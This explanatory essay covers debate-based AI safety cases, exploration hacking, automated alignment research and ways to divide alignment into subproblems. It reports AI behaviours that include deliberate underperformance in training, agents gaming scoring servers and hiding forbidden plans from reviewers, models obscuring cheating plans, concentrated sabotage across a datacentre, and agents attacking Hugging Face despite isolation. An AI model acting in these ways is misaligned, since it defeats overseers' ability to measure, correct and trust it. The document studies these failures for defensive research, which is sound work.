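Developers usually judge that training has finished when the scores stop rising, but scores would also stop rising if a model was deliberately underperforming. In exploration hacking, a model avoids behaviour that training would reward, so that training never reinforces it. For example, a model trained to debate might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Its win rate then levels off, and the developers wrongly conclude that it is debating as well as it can.

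Buhl and colleagues therefore require an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. In May 2025 they did not know how to get a robust one, and called this a major gap. They had several ideas:

- Sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate how much a debater could gain from more exploration.
- Freeze one debater and train the other to beat it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it was not exploration hacking.
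- Use the structure of the model's weights to find out whether some extra training data would have an unusually large effect on its reward.

The last idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that some researchers apply to neural networks. Ordinary learning theory guarantees efficient convergence only where the errors form a single bowl, so that every step downhill leads towards the bottom. The errors of neural networks do not have this shape. To close the gap in the safety case, learning theorists would therefore need to work out how to show that a network has stopped at the best strategy available.

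A theorist can work on this question without defining what it means for a model to "scheme". But Buhl and colleagues call their claim that exploration hacking is the main obstacle "mostly a hunch", and they leave the evidence box for it blank. Training might also get stuck at a mediocre strategy without any exploration hacking.

### Rewarding correct answers

The second claim is that debaters who play well give correct answers almost every time. There is no answer key to check this against, so Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that pursues every argument and counterargument to the end and asks a judge about each one. This process would take far too many resources to run. A developer has to show that a debate gives nearly the same answers as the process, and that the process gives true answers.

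A debate can give a different answer if one side uses an obfuscated argument, which contains a mistake that neither debater can feasibly find. Beth Barnes discovered the problem at OpenAI in experiments where people debated physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Geoffrey Irving, who hired her and later became UK AISI's chief scientist, described the experiments in an 80,000 Hours interview on 29 June 2026. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules but got stuck on this one. A dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument with a mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater could say that something seemed wrong but, when asked, could not say where.

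Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a mathematical example. Suppose $x$ is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that $x$ is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that $x$ is prime. To support this, it divides the numbers between 1 and $x$ into ranges, for example ten, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but has to guess which to challenge. When it chooses a range, the dishonest debater divides that range in the same way.

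In a 2024 protocol, some of the same researchers avoided the problem by making the debater write out the entire argument. For a computer program, the debater would have to document an answer to every plausible objection to every piece of code. This requirement loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

Prover-estimator debate keeps the shorter format but changes the second debater's job. The first debater, the prover, divides its answer into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, does not have to find the false one and only gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim and bets that the estimator's probability is too low or too high. In a simplified version with one round, the prover's reward is

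$R = s(z - p)$

where $p$ is the estimator's probability, $z$ is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if it is false, and $s$ is +1 if the prover bet "too low" and −1 if it bet "too high".

Suppose exactly one of the ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one and bets that its probability is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average reward is $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$. Betting that the probability is too high also averages zero, so the prover gains nothing on average from a mistake it cannot locate.

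In the full protocol, the betting continues through several levels, with higher stakes each time, until a human judges the final claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win whatever the estimator does. They also prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average without vastly more computation. But their bound on the estimator's work contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims at each step. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to divide its argument into very few parts at a time.

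An argument is suitable only if it is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts change the conclusion only slightly. If each part is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion may be wrong with probability up to $\rho\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. In a chain of ten steps that all have to be true, $\rho$ is 10, so if each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion may have up to a 10 per cent chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with weighing a body of evidence. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are.

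Stability also affects how much computation the protocol needs. With $d$ levels of debate, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. For three levels, this minimum is 1/256 if $\rho$ is 4 but only 1/10,000 if $\rho$ is 10. The estimator has to be accurate enough for such small rewards to matter, which takes more computation. If the prover cannot find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its answer even if it is true, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

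Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate before its proof was public. In a version of their paper dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclose that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of them found and fixed it. The theoretical gap is therefore narrower than in May 2025, but nobody has shown that the questions an AI company would ask usually have stable arguments, and Buhl and colleagues also left that part of their argument blank.

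The practical evidence is weaker. In earlier experiments, debate helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but the benefit did not carry over to cases with little or no difference in information. Those cases are closer to the situation that matters here, where the debater is more capable than the judge and not just better informed. Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of debate, whereas people can argue for hours. The corrected theorem appeared a few weeks later, but it does not help models that cannot sustain a debate.

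Even the exhaustive process would give false answers if the judges were wrong in a consistent direction. Random mistakes should average out over training, but a bias the debaters can exploit would not. UK AISI proposes assuming that judges are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions. The protocol would then check whether mistakes on that share could reverse the conclusion, and report uncertainty if they could. Complexity theorists can look for such a protocol while cognitive scientists study which mistakes people make.

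A prover might also use a word in different senses in different claims. Protocols with cross-examination catch this by penalizing inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not. Buhl and colleagues hope someone will combine the two.

### Staying honest in use

The third claim fails if unfamiliar questions make the system less honest in deployment, or if it only pretended to be honest in training. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose continuing to train the system during deployment. The company would use debates to assess each answer and action, and would retrain the system at regular intervals. The final research paper would go through several more debates, and staff would use it only if it passed them all.

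This works only if the stakes are low. To test that, a developer can multiply the most damage one decision could do by the number of decisions before the next round of training. The result has to be small compared with what is at stake. A system that controlled a power grid might fail this test, because a single wrong command could cause a blackout before anyone retrained it.

For high-stakes uses, a developer would have to find out beforehand whether the system behaves badly in any situation. UK AISI calls this problem "eliciting bad contexts". The task is to find an input on which a model behaves badly, even though it behaves well on ordinary inputs. For example, a coding agent might write secure code except when a request mentions one particular customer. Testers who tried thousands of ordinary requests would probably never mention that customer. Pfau expects an efficient search to need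 tools that examine the model's internals.

The same search could help against exploration hacking. A debater that withholds a counterargument in training might reveal it in another context, and finding that context would show that the debater had held back.

UK AISI considers this a good example of a useful subproblem. Interpretability researchers can work on it without decoding an entire neural network, and debate researchers can assume that someone else will solve it. But the safety case would then depend on it in two places. If the search fails, developers may be unable to rule out either exploration hacking in training or bad behaviour in high-stakes use.

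### Rare errors

Suppose the first three claims hold and the system is wrong once in every 10,000 answers. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 10,000 answers is

$1 - (1 - 1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63$

or 63 per cent. If a single error could cause a disaster, this would be far too high. The fourth claim is that it can't, because effective sabotage would take several bad actions during one stay in the datacentre. If it took five bad actions out of 10,000, the chance would fall to about 0.4 per cent. If it took ten, it would be about one in nine million.

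These calculations fail if the model can choose when to err. Over 100 stays of 10,000 actions each, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 allows 100 errors. A model could sabotage one project by making all 100 errors in a single stay and none in the other 99, and its average error rate would be the same. UK AISI points out that standard learning theory treats failures as random, whereas an advanced model might control them.

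Buhl and colleagues try to allow for this. They assume that every error does as much harm as it could, and that the datacentre is reset so that errors cannot build up from one stay to the next. But they recognise that the system might interfere with the reset, or that copies of it might follow the same plan without communicating because they are the same model. OpenAI also tried to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and failed. The datacentre in the sketch would be more tightly sealed, but a developer would still need strong evidence that the isolation worked.

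UK AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* turns this gap into a task for interpretability researchers, which is to ensure that the errors left after training have no pattern that a system could use to subvert people's intentions. Theorists could also look for ways to combine many outputs so that no important decision rests on a single one.

A system might also do harm without giving a wrong answer. Pfau's example is a research assistant that gives reasonable advice every time but always steers people away from one promising line of work. UK AISI wants a method of "unexploitable search", which would choose among good answers at random so that a model could not favour those that served a hidden aim.

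Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give theoretical grounds for this worry. They analyse the 2024 protocol, in which a debater estimates a probability at each step and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. A debater can shade its estimates slightly up or down to convey information the judge never asked about. Each estimate conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the debater can still win. Holland and colleagues propose checking for a persistent bias over several rounds. This requires extra work from the judge and limits only the strategy they studied.

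Buhl and colleagues had already listed true but misleading statements among the defeaters of their fourth claim. Holland's result makes this defeater harder to treat as minor.

### The Alignment Project's questions

UK AISI wants to fund work on methods besides debate. It backs The Alignment Project, an international fund with other government, industry and philanthropic supporters. The fund's agenda covers control as well as alignment. It lists questions for particular disciplines, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. A learning theorist can go straight to the questions on learning theory.

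UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* is the part for people who study how to refine a model after its initial training. For most topics, it summarises the problem, explains why it matters and lists established subproblems, then questions on which the institute knows of no earlier work.

One topic is consistency training, which rewards a model when its answers predict one another and do not conflict. For example, a model that says one drug works better than another should not say the reverse when the question is rephrased. UK AISI cites a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which this method nearly matched training on labelled examples. The method might help supervise a model's advice on an experiment whose results will not arrive for months. But a model can be consistently wrong, so researchers also need to know whether the method would correct a misaligned model. They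 also do not know whether a model that is consistent on any fixed number of questions will be consistent overall.

A second topic is reward models, which learn to predict human judgements so that people do not have to rate every output. When developers catch a model cheating, they usually fix the training task it exploited. After many fixes, the remaining cheats may be the hardest to detect. UK AISI asks theorists to model this process and work out whether it produces increasingly complex forms of cheating. This question would matter even if debate fails.

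The agenda uses the method's format even where it does not follow the method's logic. The entries on post-training explain why each problem matters, but they do not tie it to a step in a written safety case. Someone who solved the consistency problem could not tell from its entry which claim the solution supported, or what else that claim required. The Alignment Project also acknowledges that its coverage is uneven. Many of the alignment questions concern scalable oversight and debate, because the teams have worked mostly on those areas.

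### Parallel work and ten times as many theorists

UK AISI describes most of its debate problems as "parallelizable and modular", meaning that people can understand and solve each one without waiting for progress on the others. It also claims that existing problems could occupy ten times the number of theorists who now work on alignment.

The repair of the prover-estimator theorem is some evidence for the first claim. Three researchers at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found and corrected a mistake in the definition of stability without having to settle whether models hack their exploration or whether a datacentre is secure.

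However, the repair also shows that the problems depend on one another. UK AISI wants experimenters to test whether stability is a problem in practice, but a test designed around the earlier definition might have measured the wrong thing. Buhl and colleagues also point out that evidence that a model has explored thoroughly is much less useful if the game rewards the wrong answers. The institute says alignment methods must solve scalable oversight, exploration and worst-case guarantees "in combination".

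Some of the plan's creators now emphasise these connections. In 2026 Irving, Jacob Pfau and other members of the team left to found the non-profit Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory. Resolution argues that different areas progress faster within one organisation because partial success in one can fill a gap in another. For example, a debate game with a safe equilibrium is useless if practical training never reaches it, and learning theory may show which equilibria training can reach. If separate organisations share ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives within a few years, they will have few chances to combine those ideas.

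Resolution was also arguing for funding one large organisation, so it had a reason to stress the benefits of size. Even so, it plans to pursue many lines of research at once, under directors with substantial autonomy. The most plausible reading is that people can start on most of the problems separately, but someone has to keep checking that the answers fit together. A funder that paid only for the separate projects would leave that checking unfunded.

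The second claim is harder to test because UK AISI does not say how many theorists it is multiplying by ten. Its list has seven theoretical problems from the debate work, plus others from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. UK AISI concedes that many problems on its full list are not yet concrete enough to work on. Still, a single entry can support many projects, as the range of ideas about exploration hacking shows, and Irving said in June 2026 that researchers had tried very little theory. There is probably work for many more theorists, but the list does not show whether that means three, ten or thirty times as many.

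People who can lead the work may be harder to find. Resolution says that one bottleneck to spending money on alignment is a shortage of experienced researchers who can found teams, and it does not currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring. Irving said that UK AISI found it much easier to recruit talented junior researchers than senior ones. Ten times as many theorists would need many more people to supervise them and choose good problems.

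Irving has also changed his own approach. At UK AISI the team tried to build up the field, whereas Resolution is investing more heavily in automated research. He expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments because a proof can be checked mechanically. Resolution accepts that AI systems still lack the best researchers' judgement about which theorems are worth proving, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. But problems with every term defined and a clear test of success are the easiest to give to a machine as well as to an outside theorist. If automated research keeps improving, alignment may need fewer new people to prove theorems than UK AISI expected in 2025, and more people who can decide what to prove.

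## Writing a subproblem that others can work on

A safety case sketch ends with a list of gaps, but an outside researcher needs a more precise problem statement to start work on one. Suppose a gap is the claim that a monitor will catch any coding agent that sabotages a company's software. A researcher given only that sentence would not know which kinds of sabotage to look for, or how much sabotage the monitor is allowed to miss. They could work for a year without being able to tell whether they had succeeded.

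A workable statement has six parts. For the monitor, an imaginary company might write:

- **The larger claim it serves.** If the monitor works, sabaotaged code will not reach customers.
- **The assumptions allowed.** The agent writes down its reasoning and has not learned to disguise it. Another team is checking this.
- **A test bed.** There are 1,000 records of agents at work, and 100 of them contain planted sabotage.
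- **A baseline.** The present monitor catches 60 of the 100 and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the honest records.
- **A measure of success.** The score is the number of sabotaged records caught at the same rate of false alarms.
- **A result that would count as failure.** The new monitor catches no more than the old one, or catches more only for the kinds of sabotage it trained on.

The assumptions narrow the problem most, and UK AISI values safety case sketches partly because they show which assumptions a researcher may use. The larger claim determines how well a solution must perform. Catching 95 out of 100 might be plenty if people also review the code, but not nearly enough if the monitor is the only safeguard.

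The test bed is often the hardest part to supply. Researchers have developed three templates for building one, using existing models as stand-ins for future systems.

### Three templates

The first template is sandwiching, which grew out of a proposal by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, she suggested that researchers practise on existing models that are, or could be, better than people at some task. In a sandwiching experiment, the model sits between people who know less and people who know more. The less expert people answer questions with the model's help, and researchers then check their answers against the experts'. For example, a model might read a whole scientific paper while its supervisors see only the abstract. A separate group reads the whole paper and supplies the correct answers.

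UK AISI measures success by how closely the human-model pair matches the expert. Suppose novices alone answer 50 questions out of 100 correctly, the model alone answers 65 and experts answer 90. A novice who reaches 80 with the model's help has found a way to use its knowledge without accepting all its mistakes. A score of only 65 may mean the novice is just copying the model.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an early experiment of this kind. Participants answered questions about a story under a time limit, with help from a chat assistant. The instructions suggested asking the assistant for exact quotations, which participants could search for in the text, or for the best arguments for and against each answer. They also warned that the assistant tended not to contradict itself, so one mistake often affected its later replies, and said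 that resetting it could help. Participants found effective ways to get reliable information from an unreliable model, according to *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024).

Sandwiching works only where experts can supply the answers. UK AISI warns that such tasks may be unusually easy for alignment methods, and so may not reveal how those methods fail. It suggests also arguing theoretically that a method will work on harder tasks, then testing the argument's assumptions on current models.

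The second template, weak-to-strong generalisation, replaces the novice with a weak AI model. OpenAI researchers introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They train a small model on a task and have it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then train a larger model on those labels, and compare it with a copy of the larger model that learned from correct labels. The measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

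$\text{PGR} = \dfrac{\text{result} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$

Suppose the small model gets 60 per cent of the test questions right, and the larger model gets 80 per cent when taught by the small model and 90 per cent when taught with correct labels. The share recovered is (80 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 20/30, or about 0.67. It would be 0 if the larger model did only as well as the small model that taught it, 1 if it did as well as it does with correct labels, and negative if it did worse than the small model.

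The student can beat the teacher because it may already be able to do the task, and the labels only have to show it which task to do. But it can also learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective, and advises against training the strong model on weak labels for too long.

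This template needs no human participants, so researchers can repeat it cheaply. However, a small model's mistakes may not resemble a person's. The measure is also unstable when the gap is narrow. If the weak supervisor scores 60 and the ceiling is 62, a chance gain of one point counts as closing half the gap.

In the third template, researchers build a model organism, which is a model with a deliberate fault, to test whether a remedy removes the fault. UK AISI proposes a contest between two teams. A red team gives a model a misaligned goal, using whatever training data and methods it likes within a limit on computing power. A second team then applies an alignment method without knowing what the red team did. The contest measures how much of the planted behaviour remains.

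For example, the red team might train a model to favour one supplier whenever it drafts a contract. If the model does so in 90 of 100 drafts before treatment and 10 of 100 afterwards, the method has removed most of the behaviour. The secrecy matters because a team that knew about the supplier could train the model on contracts, and the result would not show whether its method works on unknown faults.

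Model organisms also let researchers study a failure before it occurs naturally. For example, UK AISI wants people to train models to engage in exploration hacking, so that others can test ways of preventing it. But a planted fault may be easier or harder to remove than one that arises by itself.

### A conceptual problem open to anyone

Some problems are hard to fit into any of these templates. One is Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), for which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes in early 2022. ARC describes the goal roughly as getting models to answer straightforward questions honestly when they know the answer.

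In ARC's standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The people would see nothing wrong, but the system may have worked out that the diamond is gone. The people want to train the system to tell them when this happens.

They can train it on cases where they know what happened. But, as in the maze with red doors, two different models would do equally well in training. One reports what it knows, and the other reports what a person watching the camera would believe. ARC asked for a training method that would reliably produce a model that reports what it knows.

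The statement had a clear purpose and clear assumptions, but no test bed or score. Instead, ARC looked for counterexamples, meaning plausible ways that training could go wrong even with the proposed method. An entrant could learn that a proposal had failed, but not that it worked, since someone might still think of a new counterexample.

ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people had submitted 30 proposals by mid-January, and that ARC awarded eight of them a total of $70,000. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Outsiders working from a written problem statement could therefore produce ideas worth paying for within weeks.

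The contest did not solve the problem. ARC later described formalising the "presumption of independence" as central to its approach to ELK. This presumption is the habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Formalising it is also an open problem, but it is more mathematical and looks much less like the original. Judging the contest also took a lot of work, because someone who understood ELK had to read and attack each proposal, whereas scoring a weak-to-strong experiment requires only a set of correct labels.

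### AI agents on problems with a score

The work needed to judge a proposal matters more now that AI agents can produce proposals far faster than people. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to train a model to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Each agent began with a different, vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. The agents ran their own experiments, shared results on a forum and sent predictions to a server that returned a score.

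Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and recovered at most 23 per cent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics and 47 per cent on coding, but their second-best made the model worse at coding.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the company chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", because it had a single objective measure of success. In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery, privacy violations and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

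Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another AI model checked the code against the rules, such as not using benchmark questions as training data and not having the small model imitate a stronger one. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

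For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the gap closed between the untrained model and a perfect result:

$\text{closed}(b) = \dfrac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$

A model that improved from 0.5 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, would have closed 0.6 of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root. If a method closed 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average would be 0.6, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by ignoring a difficult benchmark. A model might also resist harmful requests by becoming useless, so Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced its performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

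The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced the bad behaviour in almost every test with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to bring it out.

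For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. They had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average, and each had up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which methods are compared. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average and the human ideas 20 per cent, but Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

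Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. This suggests the agents did not need help choosing a method. However, people had still chosen the failures, the models and the benchmarks.

The paper's first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". This narrower claim fits the evidence better, since the agents worked only on failures that other researchers could already measure in several ways.

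### A good score without a solution

Wen and colleagues tried to make their test beds hard to cheat on, but the agents found several ways to raise the score without improving weak supervision. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose it. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge to see which ones worked. Both shortcuts bypass the weak teacher, which stands in for human overseers, so we cannot learn from them how people might supervise a stronger system.

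Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server. Each question had two possible answers, so an agent could submit the same predictions twice with one changed and see which version scored higher. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they tried to fix the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected the cheating and disqualified those entries.

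Chen and colleagues used tighter rules, but still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the monitor that looked for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most cases, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning.

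A method can also fit the measure too closely without any cheating. Chen and colleagues found that improvements to a model on a single benchmark did not carry over to others. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain could have been due to chance. The method relied on the stronger model's own preferences between replies, and this signal was too weak in the new setting. The researchers suspect that eliciting those preferences better might have helped.

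The same concern applies to the most striking result in the August study. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, it closed 65 per cent of the gap as measured by Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising the Petri score, whereas in the experiments on small models Petri was an independent check.

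A problem statement for agents therefore has to spell out rules that a human researcher would probably take for granted, such as not reading the answers off the scoring server. The problem also needs a test that the agents never see and someone to examine how the winning method works.

### Questions without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to supply more of the problem statement itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data.

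Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but they dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for around 42 hours but stopped after five. The other agent tried several ways to detect changed data, found that none worked, and argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist.

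Both agents could ask another AI model to review their drafts. In fifteen rounds of review, that model never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The two studies used the same model, but they differed in who supplied each part of the problem:

| Part of the statement | Ten alignment failures | Two open-ended questions |
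|---|---|---|
| Test bed | Researchers chose the models and validated the benchmarks | Agents chose or made their own data |
| Baseline | The untrained model's score | Agents decided what to compare their results with |
| Measure of success | The share of the gap closed | The original authors' judgement |
| Result that counts as failure | No gain on some benchmark, or a loss of general ability | Agents decided when to abandon an idea |

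The reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments and to the conclusions the agents drew from them. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people had decided most of these things before the agents began.

Two papers are not much evidence. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work, and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the original authors also co-wrote the evaluation, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, but have not tested newer models yet. They found no significant cheating, and the agents reported their negative results honestly but overinterpreted them.

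For now, the best subproblems to delegate are those where a computer can easily score each attempt and people can tell when the score is misleading. Weak-to-strong experiments meet the first condition, and so do many model organisms once someone has built them. In sandwiching, agents could propose methods, but each trial still needs human participants. ELK in its original form is a poor candidate because an expert has to look for flaws in every proposal.

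If people delegate such problems too early, mistakes may go unnoticed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. If people know that AI agents have failed to find an alignment method, they can hold back the next system. But if the agents produce a convincing safety assessment with an error that neither people nor other agents spot, people may release a misaligned system because they believe it is safe. This could happen even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work.

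Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge fuzzier work. If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, it could score work on open-ended questions too. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts found, but gave them little more weight than minor faults. Both of the papers reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

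## Checking whether the parts add up

A team can solve a well-written subproblem without helping to answer the question it came from. The imaginary team's monitor might catch 95 of the 100 sabotaged records, but the company might then find that its newest agent disguises its reasoning, a possibility the problem statement had allowed the team to ignore. The fault would lie in how the problem was divided rather than in the team's work. This can happen in at least four ways.

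### Separate solutions that do not combine

The parts of alignment depend on one another, so one team's solution may stop working when another team applies its own. When a developer trained a model not to plan to cheat, the model learned to obscure its plans. A training team could report success because fewer transcripts showed such plans, while a monitoring team that relied on reading the plans would have lost its main source of evidence.

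The division into outer and inner alignment has a similar weakness. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, has complained that it does not separate the problems cleanly enough for research. Suppose a developer gives a model the wrong objective, which is an outer failure. If they wrap the model in a harmless program and call the whole package "the AI", the fault lies inside the AI and looks like an inner failure, even though the danger is the same.

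One reply is to divide up the situations a solution has to cover rather than the solution itself. A company building a self-driving car could split the work into seeing and steering, or into motorways and city streets. If it solves only motorways, the car can still drive there, whereas a car that can see but not steer can't go anywhere.

Christiano prefers to divide alignment into low-stakes situations, where no single error does much harm, and high-stakes ones. Solutions to both would together cover the whole problem. A method for low-stakes situations is useful even if nobody solves the high-stakes ones, and researchers developing it can assume that no single error will do much harm.

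Dividing alignment into low-stakes and high-stakes situations requires people to know which kind they are in. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be working in isolation, but they attacked Hugging Face. For a sufficiently capable system, there may be no low-stakes situations. If every alignment problem shares the same central difficulty, dividing the situations leaves that difficulty in each part. Nobody yet knows whether people can align modestly capable systems without a general theory of how minds work.

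A planner has reason to suspect this failure when one team's improvement makes another team's results worse, or when people agree on what went wrong but not on whose problem it was.

### The hardest part left for last

Suppose a company knows how to test a model for dangerous skills and log its actions, but not how to find out what goals the model has. Its researchers will probably work on better tests and logs.

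The case for determining a model's goals first is that the other work may be worth little without knowing them. If the company finds that it cannot determine them, it may need a different plan, which it would be better to know early. If it succeeds, the answer may change what the tests and logs have to record.

Starting with the hardest part makes most sense if the whole problem can be solved, people can't get most of the benefit without solving the hardest part, and they can't easily check that the easier parts work.

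A programmer who defended this reply in an online discussion gave the example of a childcare booking service. The company wants its calendar to be always available and always up to date, but no system can guarantee both when the network fails. A company that insisted on solving this first would never open. If the company instead accepts an occasional double booking, it can move on to checking the childminders' licences.

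The disagreement depends on whether alignment can tolerate minor failures, as a booking system can tolerate an occasional double booking. The programmer's opponent argued that it cannot, because a powerful AI system that people understood 90 per cent could still kill everyone. The programmer doubted that any single system would be in a position to do so. If harm instead comes from many systems over time, a partial solution would prevent some of it.

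Großmann's argument that alignment is unsolvable is also a reason not to devote all effort to the hardest part. Still, someone should work on it, since even a convincing proof that it is impossible would change everyone else's plans. A growing list of results that all assume a solution to the same problem is a warning sign if the description of that problem stays the same from year to year.

### A definition that removes a problem

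In 2018 Christiano proposed calling an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. On this definition, an aligned system can still misjudge what the person wants or fail to achieve it. Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote Google DeepMind's plan, described this as separating motivation from competence. He argued that the urgent part of the problem lies in motivation, because a system that is trying to help will make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction.

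Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, objected that the definition moves urgent problems out of "alignment" and implies that they matter less. These problems include helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems. Even a well-meaning system might corrupt people's values, for example by producing a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

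Christiano replied that these problems are real but need different methods, so they should have their own name. He agreed that definitions shouldn't settle priorities. He guessed that work on these problems was perhaps a tenth as cost-effective as work on alignment in his sense. Dai answered that, by his count, about 20 people were working full time on motivation and nobody on the corruption of values, which deserved two people even if it was a tenth as important. Christiano accepted that ratio.

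So they disagreed about the size of the risk but could agree on a staffing plan, which differed from what the field was doing. Dai thought the division could be very useful for breaking up the problem, and objected only to the claim that it separates urgent problems from non-urgent ones. He later conceded that he seemed to have lost the argument over the word "alignment".

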